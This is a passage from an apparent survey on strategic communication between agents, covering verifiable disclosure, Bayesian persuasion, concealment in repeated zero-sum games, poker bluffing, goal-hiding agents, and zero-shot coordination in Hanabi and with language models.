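If a sender can withhold evidence but not fake it, it may reveal everything even though its messages are costless and its interests differ from the receiver's. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) distinguishes such games of verifiable disclosure from cheap talk. Suppose the truck can be at six positions, 20 metres apart, from 0 to 100 metres. The scout still wants the follower 10 metres too far along, and can either send its genuine camera image or stay silent. If the truck is at 100, the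 scout sends the image, because silence would make the follower stop short. Silence then means that the truck is at 80 or below, so the scout also sends the image when the truck is at 80. The same reasoning applies to each lower position, until silence can only mean 0 metres. If this counts as an extreme case of differing costs, with lies infinitely costly, the claim rules out much less than it seems to.

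The essay also claims that no language could consist mostly of lies, because nobody could learn what its words meant. A commenter replied with a counterexample in which people name a rock's true colour 40 per cent of the time and otherwise name a wrong colour at random. If there are ten equally likely colours, hearing "red" still raises the probability that the rock is red from 10 to 40 per cent.

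Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, tested more systematically whether communication requires common interest. They generated games with three equally likely states, three signals that didn't affect payoffs, and three acts, and drew both players' payoffs at random. They measured common interest by how similarly the players ranked the acts in each state, and sampled 1,500 games at each level of common interest. They then searched for equilibria in which the receiver's acts depended on the state, which is possible only if the receiver uses informative signals.

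The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. But a few had one even when the players ranked the acts in exactly opposite orders in every state. In this simplified example of theirs, each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act B | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act C | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

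In one equilibrium, the sender shows green in state 1, blue in state 3, and either color with equal probability in state 2. The receiver chooses A on green. On blue, it chooses B two-thirds of the time and C otherwise. The receiver would prefer C in state 1, but green could also mean state 2, where C would earn it nothing, so it chooses A, which gives both players 5. The receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, compared with 1.58 for a perfect code.

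The players do have some common interest, because their second-best outcome in state 1 is almost as good for both as their best. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez used a stricter measure that accounts for this and still found cases with no common interest. They do not claim that such equilibria exist when one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The example is also fragile, since the receiver could ignore the signals and always choose A without losing anything. The LessWrong claim is therefore too strong as a general law, but it is a good guide to what usually happens. The exceptions are equilibria found by computer search, and learning agents might never reach them.

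### Persuasion by commitment

On the dock, the scout would lose 100 points instead of about 408 if it could commit to exact reports. A sender that can commit to a disclosure rule before it sees the facts can also choose one that reveals only part of the truth. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, and they call the wider study of such rules information design.

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard example in which a professor recommends students to a company. One student in three is strong. The company gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 whenever the company hires anyone. If the professor could say anything, the professor would praise every student equally, and the company would ignore the praise and hire nobody.

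Suppose the professor instead commits to recommending every strong student and a fraction x of the weak ones. The company's average gain per student from following the recommendations is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × x × (−1)

This is at least zero as long as x is no more than 1/2. Lin and colleagues call a condition of this kind an obedience constraint, because it ensures that the receiver does at least as well by following the advice as by ignoring it. The professor does best by going right up to the limit:

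| Disclosure rule | Professor's average reward | Company's average reward | Information about the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same letter for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Recommend only strong students | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.92 bits |
| Recommend strong students and half of the weak ones | 2/3 | 0 | 0.25 bits |

Under the last rule, half of the recommended students are strong, so the company is only just willing to hire them. The company acts on real information but earns no more than it would by hiring nobody, so the professor gets all the benefit.

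The commitment is essential because the professor will always be tempted to recommend a student they know is weak. If the company suspected that the professor gave in, it would stop trusting the letters. A professor who deals with many employers over time might keep to the rule to protect their reputation, but this works only if employers can find out how earlier recommendations turned out.

### Persuasion between learning agents

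Learning agents do not usually announce a rule, so the receiver must learn from experience whether the sender's messages are worth following. The two agents therefore face the joint exploration problem again, and it is harder here because the sender may also have an incentive to deceive.

Lin and colleagues changed the sender's training in two ways. Their signalling gradient includes how a message changes the receiver's action probabilities, whereas an ordinary policy gradient treats the message like any other action. They also penalised the sender when its messages violated a version of the obedience constraint, under which the receiver should do at least as well by responding to the message it received as by responding as if it had received any other. The messages can describe the state instead of recommending an action, which gives the receiver more to learn from and makes an occasional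 mistake less damaging.

In the recommendation task, senders trained with the constraint reached the outcome that is best for the professor. Without the constraint, the company ended up ignoring the letters, whichever of the two gradients the agents used. Lin and colleagues also tried the older method of passing gradients from the receiver to the sender, which produced honest letters. Under that method the sender learns to help the receiver, so it gives up the professor's advantage.

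In the other task, set on small grids, the receiver wanted green apples but could not see any apples. The sender could see them all but could not move, and earned a reward only when the receiver reached a red one. The signalling gradient was important here, probably because each message affected a series of later moves.

The constraint replaces the professor's commitment, but the designers imposed it. Training also gave the sender access to the receiver's policy, which an independent competitor would be unlikely to share. The experiments therefore show that designers can train a self-interested sender to send messages that the receiver benefits from following. The runs without the constraint suggest that two selfish learners may not achieve this on their own. The designers can also decide how much the receiver benefits. When Lin and colleagues required the receiver to gain more from following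 the messages, the sender's letters became more honest.

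## What do competitors give away, and when should they hide it?

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to trust the other's cheap talk. A player that knows more can stay silent, but it still has to act, and its opponent can learn from its actions. The opponent learns too late if they play only once, but in a repeated game the informed player has to decide when to use what it knows. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) describes this as a choice between exploiting the information for a short-term gain and concealing it to keep a long-term advantage.

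Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked on this problem between 1965 and 1968 for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Their papers, collected in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information, vol 1* (Aumann, 1995), grew out of negotiations over gradual disarmament. Neither side could tell what an agreement was worth because it was unsure about the other's weapons.

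### One secret, many mornings

Suppose the warehouse scout has a rival. For a whole season, valuable parcels arrive at only one of the two bays, which is equally likely to be north or south. Only the scout knows which one. Each morning, the scout and the rival choose a bay simultaneously. The scout takes a point from the rival if it goes to the valuable bay and the rival goes to the other one. Otherwise the score doesn't change. The rival sees where the scout went but doesn't learn the score until the season ends.

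The payoff table has the scout's choices (north, south) as rows and the rival's (south, north) as columns. If the north bay is valuable, the table is diag(1, 0), with a 1 in the top left and zeros elsewhere. If the south bay is valuable, it is diag(0, 1), with the 1 in the bottom right. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, uses the same two tables to introduce Aumann and Maschler's model.

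If the scout drives straight to the valuable bay on the first morning, it earns half a point on average. But the rival now knows which bay is valuable and can go there every day, so the scout earns nothing for the rest of the season.

The scout can instead ignore what it knows and toss a coin each morning to choose a bay. It is then at a different bay from the rival half the time, and in half of those cases it is at the valuable one. This earns the scout an average of 1/4 of a point per morning, whatever the rival does. Over three or more mornings, tossing a coin earns more than the direct approach. The scout can also toss the coin until the last morning and then go to the valuable bay, since it no longer needs to hide what it knows.

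If the signs of the payoffs are reversed, the scout loses a point to the rival whenever the scout goes to the marked bay and the rival goes to the other one. If the scout tosses a coin to choose a bay, it loses 1/4 of a point per morning on average. If it always avoids the marked bay, it reveals its secret on the first morning but never loses anything. The rival learns exactly as much as it did from the direct approach in the first game, but can't use the knowledge to win points.

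### The concavification theorem

To find out how much an informed player should reveal in general, Aumann and Maschler first asked what it could earn by revealing nothing. Let p be the probability that the rival gives to the north bay, and let u(p) be the average payoff the scout can secure if it ignores its secret. In the first game, the scout should go north with probability 1 − p, which gives

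u(p) = p(1 − p)

Reversing the signs gives u(p) = −p(1 − p). The graph changes from a hill with a peak of 1/4 at p = 1/2 to a valley with a low point of −1/4 there.

The theorem says that in a long game, the informed player can secure the value at p of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, and no more. A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. One can picture a string pulled tight over the top of u. Where u is already concave, the string follows it, and elsewhere the string forms a straight bridge between two peaks. As a formula,

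cav u(p) = max Σₛ λₛ u(pₛ), where Σₛ λₛ pₛ = p

Each pₛ is a belief that the rival might hold after seeing the informed player's first move, and each λₛ is the probability that the rival ends up with that belief. The λₛ add up to 1. The condition on the right holds because a Bayesian observer's belief after the move must, on average, equal the belief before it. If one move would raise the belief, another must lower it enough to balance.

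In the first game, every split of the rival's belief hurts the scout. For example, if the belief moved from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4, the scout could secure 3/16 instead of 1/4. In the second game, the best split moves the belief to 0 or 1, where the scout loses nothing.

Revealing only part of the information is best when the string bridges a dip between two peaks that lie short of certainty. Renault gives an example that also fits the warehouse. Each morning the scout goes to one of the bays, while the rival guesses north or south, or challenges the scout. The rival loses 4 points for a wrong guess and nothing for a right one. When the rival challenges, the scout wins 2 points if it is at the valuable bay and loses 2 if it isn't.

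If the scout always goes to the valuable bay, the rival soon guesses right every morning, and the scout earns nothing in the long run. Tossing a coin earns no more, because the rival then challenges every morning and the scout breaks even.

The scout does better by choosing once, at the start of the season. It picks the valuable bay with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, then goes to that bay every morning. The rival now believes with probability 3/4 that the scout's bay is the valuable one. If the rival challenges, it loses 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 point on average. It also loses 1 point on average if it guesses the scout's bay, because that guess is wrong a quarter of the time, and 3 points if it guesses the other bay. The scout therefore earns at least 1 point per morning on average, which is the most it can guarantee. Its choice reveals about 0.19 of the one bit it knows.

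| Game, at even odds | Ignore the secret | Reveal it fully | Best in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout gains at the valuable bay | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Scout loses at the marked bay | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess or challenge | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The professor who recommended half of the weak students split the company's beliefs in much the same way. The professor had to commit to the rule, but the scout doesn't, because a rival that plays well can limit the scout to 1 point per morning whatever the scout tries.

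### Why the scout can't do better

In Renault's proof, the extent to which the scout's choice depends on the secret on any morning equals the average distance that the rival's belief moves. The scout therefore can't use more information than it gives away, just as the follower in the matching game couldn't use more than the scout sent. The belief can't keep moving for ever, because the squares of its movements over the season add up to at most p(1 − p) on average. After some time the scout must therefore act almost as if it had no secret, and it then earns no more than u at whatever belief the rival has reached.

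In a shorter season, the scout can earn somewhat more than the theorem's limit. Renault's upper bound for the first game is 1/4 + 1/√T per morning over T mornings, or 0.35 for a hundred mornings. The informed player's advantage per round never grows as the game gets longer. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) considers games in which a player that reveals nothing breaks even at every belief. In these games, the informed player's total winnings may still grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds, because its past actions reveal what it knows.

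The rival can protect itself without knowing the scout's policy, using a method that Renault traces to David Blackwell's work on games with several payoffs at once. In the first game, the rival keeps two running averages of the scout's earnings, one calculated as if the north bay were valuable and the other as if the south bay were. It aims to keep both at or below 1/4. If only one average is above 1/4, the rival goes to that bay. If both are, it chooses a bay at random, with probabilities proportional to how far each average exceeds 1/4. In the long run, the scout then earns no more than 1/4 per morning, whichever bay is valuable and whatever policy it follows.

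The formula is also fairly robust. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends it to many games that score players by something other than their long-run average payoff. The extension covers only the amount that one side can guarantee itself, not the limit that the other side can impose on it.

### A second observer and a changing secret

The scout may want to tell one rival something that it would rather hide from another. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (Pahl, 2021) studies an informed player that plays two opponents at once, who each watch both games. Suppose the scout plays the first game against one rival and the guess-or-challenge game against another, and the same bay is valuable in both. If the rivals couldn't watch each other's games, the scout could earn 1/4 from the first and 1 from the second. But the partial revelation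 that earns 1 in the second game also moves the first rival's belief to 1/4 or 3/4, so the scout can secure only 3/16 in the first game.

Pahl proved that under certain conditions, some equilibria still give the informed player the full sum. In these equilibria, the players follow a fixed sequence of moves that reveals nothing, and punish anyone who departs from it. In other games, no equilibrium gives the informed player the full sum.

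A secret may also change during play. If the valuable parcels sometimes switch bays and only the scout notices, the rival's old observations gradually lose their value. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) works out the best policy for such games when there are two possible states and rounds follow one another quickly. The informed player reveals nothing while the rival's belief is in a range that suits the player, and lets that belief drift towards the long-run odds. When the belief is about to enter a range where staying silent would earn too little, the player starts to reveal information, and may have to do so repeatedly. If the secret were fixed, the player could reveal all it ever needs to in the first round.

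### Bluffing

Poker players get new cards for every hand, so revealing a card in one hand doesn't hurt a player in the next. But players act several times within a hand, and if they bet only with strong cards, opponents could tell from a bet that their cards were strong. Players usually avoid this by bluffing, which means betting with some weak cards as well.

Harold Kuhn's 1950 poker game is small enough to show how often competitors should hide what they know. Two players each put in one chip and get one card from a deck containing a Jack, a Queen and a King. The first player can bet one more chip or check, which means adding nothing. If the first player bets, the second can call by matching the bet, or fold and give up the chips. If the first player checks, the second can also check or bet, and the first player can then call or fold a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

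*AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the equilibria, which differ only in a number α that the first player can set anywhere from 0 to 1/3. The table gives the probability of each action:

| | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player bets | α | 0 | 3α |
| Second player calls the bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| First player calls that bet | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |

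The first player bets three times as often with a King as with a Jack. If the second player holds the Queen and sees a bet, the probability that the first player has the Jack is therefore 1/4. Calling wins the 3 chips on the table a quarter of the time and loses 1 chip otherwise, so on average it is worth the same as folding. If the first player bluffed with the Jack less often, the second player should always fold the Queen, and if the first player bluffed more often, the second player should always call.

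The second player's calls likewise make the first player indifferent between checking and bluffing with a Jack, since both lose 1 chip on average. Bluffing with Jacks helps the first player win more with Kings. If the first player bet only with Kings, the second player would fold to every bet, and each King would win 1 chip. In equilibrium, the second player sometimes calls with a Queen, so a King wins 7/6 of a chip on average. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) gives a similar explanation for a four-card, three-player version, in which opponents would call only with the Ace if a player never bet with weak cards.

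Players can also deceive by making a strong hand look weak. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) notes that the first player sometimes checks with the strongest card, hoping that the second player will bet.

The equilibria reveal different amounts of information, although the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand in all of them. If α is 0, the first player always checks, so the opening move reveals nothing about the card. If α is 1/3, the first player bets every King and a third of the Jacks, which reveals about 0.46 bits to an opponent with a Queen. Betting every King and no Jacks would reveal the full bit. The best policy therefore has to keep the second player from profiting from what a bet reveals, but it doesn't have to hide as much as possible.

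The opponent gains nothing by knowing the policy either. A first player could announce an equilibrium policy before the game and still lose only 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, because the bluffing frequencies conceal the card even when the opponent knows them.

### Poker programs and beliefs about hidden cards

The value of a program's decision in poker depends on its opponent's policy as well as the visible chips and its own card. If b is the probability that a bet is a bluff, calling with a Queen is worth 4b − 1 chips more than folding. The value of b depends on the bettor's policy, and the bettor's best policy depends on how often the other player calls with a Queen.

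*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Ju, Fang and Luo, 2024) deals with this by tracking beliefs while computing a policy. The program starts from fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds the best response to its opponent's average policy so far and mixes it into its own. At every decision point, the program also calculates the probabilities of the hidden cards, given how the players would have reached that point. It then finds the best response to those beliefs. Ju and colleagues took the idea from the Bayesian Action Decoder, which used the public belief to help partners in Hanabi.

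Many poker programs do not use beliefs, because an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game is safe whatever the player believes. Beliefs matter more when an opponent makes a mistake. If α is 0, for example, the first player should never bet, so the second player cannot use the equilibrium to calculate what an unexpected bet means. In a variant of the small poker game Leduc, the new program earned about 48.5 per cent more than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for finding equilibria, when opponents used clearly inferior actions. That result covers a small game and a particular kind of error.

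Programs for full-sized poker are already very strong. According to Ju and colleagues, an improved form of regret minimisation helped programs beat professional players at Texas hold 'em. Some newer programs are designed to win more from weak opponents than an equilibrium policy would. *AlphaExploitem* learns to exploit poor play, and its tests include matches against equilibrium policies for Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. An agent that alternates between the two seats can't do better than break even against an equilibrium policy, so these matches can only measure how much it loses.

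An agent that exploits an opponent's mistakes risks being exploited in turn. If the second player never calls with a Queen, the first player should bluff with every Jack. But if the first player also bets every King, half of the bets that a Queen faces are bluffs. A second player who notices this can gain one chip on average by calling instead of folding.

### Training agents to reveal or withhold their goals

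In these games, the informed player can work out what its opponent would do with the information. Strouse and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to hide or share its goal without ever meeting the observer. They trained Alice alone to maximise

expected reward + β × I

where I is the mutual information between her goal and her actions, given where she is. If β is positive, she earns a bonus for being easy to read. If it is negative, she pays a penalty. The designers choose the sign according to whether she will later meet a friend or a competitor.

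Their first experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with one possible goal in each of the top corners. If Alice starts in the middle of the bottom row, she needs four steps up and two sideways, in any order. When she got a bonus for revealing her goal, she tended to move sideways at once, which showed which corner she wanted. When she was penalized for revealing it, she went all the way up before turning. Both routes are equally short, so she lost no reward by hiding her goal.

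Strouse and colleagues then stopped Alice's training and introduced Bob, who had to infer the goal from her moves. Bob's time to reach the goal, relative to Alice's, was about 30 per cent longer when she had learned to hide it than when she had learned to share it. When Alice had trained without a bonus or penalty, his relative time fell between the two, but closer to the sharing case. The comparison uses the best of ten Bobs for each Alice, so it reflects a fairly capable observer rather than a typical one.

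In the second experiment, Alice had to fetch a key before she could open the right one of two doors. She could take the key for that door, which gave her goal away, or hide her goal by walking further to a master key that opened both. Bob had a shorter path to the doors. Without a penalty for revealing information about her goal, Alice always took the direct route, and Bob beat or tied with her in nearly every episode. With the penalty, she fetched the master key about half the time, and Bob beat or tied with her in much less than half of the episodes. Strouse and colleagues also cite Tsitsiklis and Xu (2018), who proved for a related problem that the longer an agent is willing to delay reaching its goal, the harder it can make the goal to predict.

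Alice does not need a model of Bob, so this approach could suit expensive robots or trading programs, for which practice against real competitors is costly or dangerous. But it treats every bit of information about the goal as equally helpful or harmful, whatever the observer could do with it. In the game with reversed signs, a penalty strong enough to keep the scout's secret would lose the scout a quarter of a point every morning, even though the rival could not use the secret. Knowing that the observer is a competitor is therefore not enough to decide whether β should be negative.

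## Why are signals learned together often lost on new partners?

Even partners with a common reward can misread one another if they learned their signals separately. In the two-bay Lewis game, some pairs of learners settle on green for north and others on green for south. Each pair then finds the truck every time. When the scout from one pair works with the follower from another, they always succeed if their codes match and always fail if they don't. Over many such pairings, they succeed half the time, no more often than with the lamp switched off.

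A larger code has the same weakness. With five bays and five colours, there are 120 perfect codes. If two training runs each settle on one at random, a colour means the same thing in both only one time in five on average, so a mixed pair again does no better than guessing. Each pair needs its code to succeed, but the game doesn't favour any code over the others.

Researchers cannot detect this problem by testing agents with the partners they trained with, which is called self-play. They therefore also use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Training agents to do well with such partners at their first meeting, without agreeing on a code beforehand, is called zero-shot coordination.

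### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two players who cannot talk. Each chooses one of ten levers. Nine are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both players choose the same lever, they get its points, and otherwise they get nothing.

In a game with ten levers, two agents score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers earn each pair 1 point, and the tenth earns 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers because the tenth would earn them less. An agent from another training run has probably settled on a different one. Agents from different runs match one time in nine, so they earn about 0.11 points on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one a player can single out without an arbitrary choice.

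The tenth lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.2, because picking at random among the other nine would earn 1/9 of a point on average. But if only two levers paid 1 point, picking between them at random would earn 0.5 on average, so players should ignore a third lever that paid 0.4, even though it stands out.

### Training over symmetries

Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to the 0.9 lever. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever would change the rewards.

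Ordinary self-play training looks for the two policies with the highest expected reward J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all symmetries φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training game. One agent's third lever may be its partner's seventh, so a habit of pulling the third lever succeeds only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the same for both. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with new partners as well as in training.

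The designers have to supply the symmetries in advance. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable but the ranks are not, because players must build each pile in order. Hu and colleagues leave automatic discovery of symmetries to future work. Their method also deliberately ignores labels that the rules don't mention, such as a red handle on one lever, although people often use them to coordinate.

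Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which lets agents see their partners' intended moves during training. They also tested an auxiliary task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable. They trained 12 agents with each method:

| Method, two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
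| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, but the cross-play scores range from near zero to near the maximum of 25. In one mismatched SAD pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read the hint as "play your second card". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already reported that teams of learning agents from different training runs scored only slightly above zero.

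Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encouraged agents to act on facts that the hints had established. Other-Play removes only codes that treat the colours differently. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play doesn't remove this code because it stays the same however the colours are relabelled, yet a new partner has no way to guess it.

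### Interpreting past actions as random

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no list of symmetries. An agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed base policy had chosen them, but assumes that from now on everyone will follow the policy it is learning. The base policy usually picks actions at random, so the agent learns from past actions only the facts they revealed.

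Hu and colleagues tested this in a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can try to guess which it is. They gain 10 points if he guesses right, lose 10 if he guesses wrong, and gain half a point if he declines to guess. Before he decides, Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point.

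Agents trained by self-play used the light as a signal, but some runs settled on "on means cat" and others on "on means dog". In cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs, they therefore gained 10 points in about half the pairings and lost 10 in the rest. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random, so he learns nothing from it and would decline to guess. Alice therefore expects half a point from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 5 from removing the barrier (10 for Bob's correct guess, minus 5 for the removal). She removes the barrier, which works with any Bob trained in the same way.

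This result depends on treating past and future differently. In cognitive hierarchies, an older approach, the first-level agent responds to a partner who acts randomly throughout the game. If Bob were that partner, he would choose at random even after seeing the pet, so Alice would lose about 4.8 points on average by removing the barrier. She ends the game instead, and agents at higher levels return to arbitrary codes for the light.

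Hu and colleagues proved that a given base policy leads to a single off-belief policy. In ordinary training, the meaning of a green lamp depends on the scout's policy, while the scout's best policy depends on how the follower reads green. Off-belief learning removes this circular dependence because the base policy fixes in advance how the follower reads green. One can then work out the best moves from last to first. If two actions are equally good, the agent takes them equally often, so separate runs cannot break the tie in different ways.

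The proof covers only games in which players take turns. Designers can convert simultaneous moves into turns by hiding the first player's move from the second, but this does not solve the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random, so each 1-point lever looks slightly better than the 0.9-point lever, and the players would again match only one time in nine.

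### Restoring some inference

Once agents have learned an off-belief policy, designers can use it as the base policy for another level of training. Suppose the warehouse scout has a lamp, and the follower can see both the lamp and where the scout drives. At level 1, the follower treats both as random. The scout still drives to the truck to earn its own point, but picks lamp colours at random because they make no difference. At level 2, the follower interprets the scout's actions as those of a level-1 scout. It can now infer from a drive north that the truck is north, but it still learns nothing from the lamp. The second level restores the follower's ability to learn from what a sensible scout would do anyway, without creating an arbitrary code.

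In Hanabi, level-1 agents tend to give facts about useful cards. A level-2 agent can therefore infer that a card its partner pointed out is more likely to be useful. The table shows average scores with the agent's training partner, with agents from other runs, and with a program that imitates human games:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
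| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Without conventions, level-1 agents score about three points lower than Other-Play agents that trained together. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. Telling a player both can take two hints, whereas a convention can mark a card as playable with one.

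By level 4 the loss in self-play has almost disappeared, so arbitrary codes add little in two-player Hanabi. They add more in other games, such as the pet game, where off-belief agents earn only half of what a pair with a shared code would. Off-belief agents also could not use the hat-puzzle code in Wang and colleagues' Implicit Channel Protocol, because it works only if everyone already knows the map.

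The higher levels also suit some partners better than others. From level 2 to level 4, the score rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with a partner that communicates mainly through colour hints, but fell from 15.99 to 14.46 with one that uses rank hints. Hu and colleagues note that people commonly adapt to a partner's habits during a game, but agents at these levels still cannot do so.

### Playing with people

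People have conventions of their own. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, estimated how much more often human players succeed than the literal content of hints would predict. Suppose a player knows only that a card is a 2, can see no other 2s, and needs a red or blue one. Four of the ten 2s are red or blue, so based on the literal hint alone, playing the card has a 60 per cent chance of failing. If such plays fail only 20 per cent of the time, the convention gap is 40 percentage points.

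The gap was 26.2 points for human pairs on an online Hanabi site. That community publishes its conventions, so the gap may be smaller among casual players. When people played with programs, the gap averaged 16.4 points and depended heavily on the program. With all three programs, people played cards whose literal probability of failure was about 40 per cent. Their plays failed 14.4 per cent of the time with a program that chose hints to prompt particular actions, but 34.4 per cent with one that did not, possibly because people kept reading hints as recommendations when the program had not chosen them for that purpose.

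Fukushima and colleagues point out that the gap doesn't prove that players share a convention, since a partner who simply hints at playable cards also produces one. They also measured the gap for off-belief agents playing among themselves. It rose from 1.6 points at the first of five levels to 21.7 at the last, as one would expect if agents at higher levels read more into their partners' choices.

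In 2020, Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee a good score with people.

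Such tests are expensive to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore built stand-ins for human players. They trained programs to imitate 101,096 two-player games from the same site, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human style. In their tests, a team that loses all its lives scores zero:

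| Partner of the human stand-in | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play agent | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

The stand-ins averaged 22.76 among themselves, so the off-belief agent came within two points of a partner that knew their conventions. It used no human data and outscored agents trained on a smaller set of human games. Other-Play's median is much higher than its average because it often did well but lost many games outright. Dizdarević and colleagues say their stand-ins still need testing against real people. Scores also don't fully measure a partner. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Siu and co-authors in which people preferred rule-based agents to learning agents that scored about as well.

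### Language models as partners

Large language models can play a game from a written description, without training together first. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, lost at least half of its two-player Hanabi games even when told the conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 such models in Hanabi teams made up of copies of one model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, even though teams kept their points after losing all their lives.

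Level-1 off-belief agents scored almost 21 points in the two-player game without conventions and under stricter scoring, so a lack of conventions does not explain the language models' scores. The language models had trouble keeping track of the game. When the models had to work out and record what each player knew, instead of receiving these deductions from the game program, o3's average score fell by about 1.2 points, and the averages for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each fell by about 3.7. Ramesh and colleagues also found that the models did not consistently infer what their teammates intended.

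Mixing language models did not cause the collapse seen in reinforcement learning agents. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised an o4-mini team's average by about 1.7 points. Changing partners may have done little harm because the models had not built private codes by training together. But this was only one pair of models, and newer models have replaced both.

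Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Hanabi*, tested giving and reading hints separately in five-player games. The player who gave a hint had to state its purpose and predict how the recipient would interpret it, and the recipient had to say what it thought the hint meant. Another language model judged how well these statements agreed. All 14 models were better at understanding a hint's purpose than at predicting how a partner would read their own hint. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 87 out of 100 for the first and 68 for the second. Models that scored higher on either measure tended to do better in the game, with correlations of 0.76 for reading hints and 0.58 for predicting the partner's reading. This doesn't establish that reading matters more, because stronger models may be better at everything.

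*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) returned to the pet game, where the models had little to keep track of. Alice should rely on the light only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that Bob shares her code, because otherwise the 5 points from removing the barrier are worth more. Yet most pairs of different models earned much less than 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, recognised that neither code was better but still chose "on means cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant "dog".

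Several models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so even a partner that knew their policy could not have learned from the light which animal it was. Replacing on and off with red and blue light, or translating the game into German, changed some models' choices although the rewards stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Instead, it turned the light on for both animals, apparently relying on a shared code that it did not have.

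More capable models did not reliably remove the barrier more often. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually removed it, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same written principles for coordinating with unfamiliar partners. With these instructions, the models consistently removed the barrier and earned 5 points. As with Other-Play, the designers had to agree beforehand on a general way of choosing, but not on what the light meant.

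## How can an observer tell whether agents are communicating?

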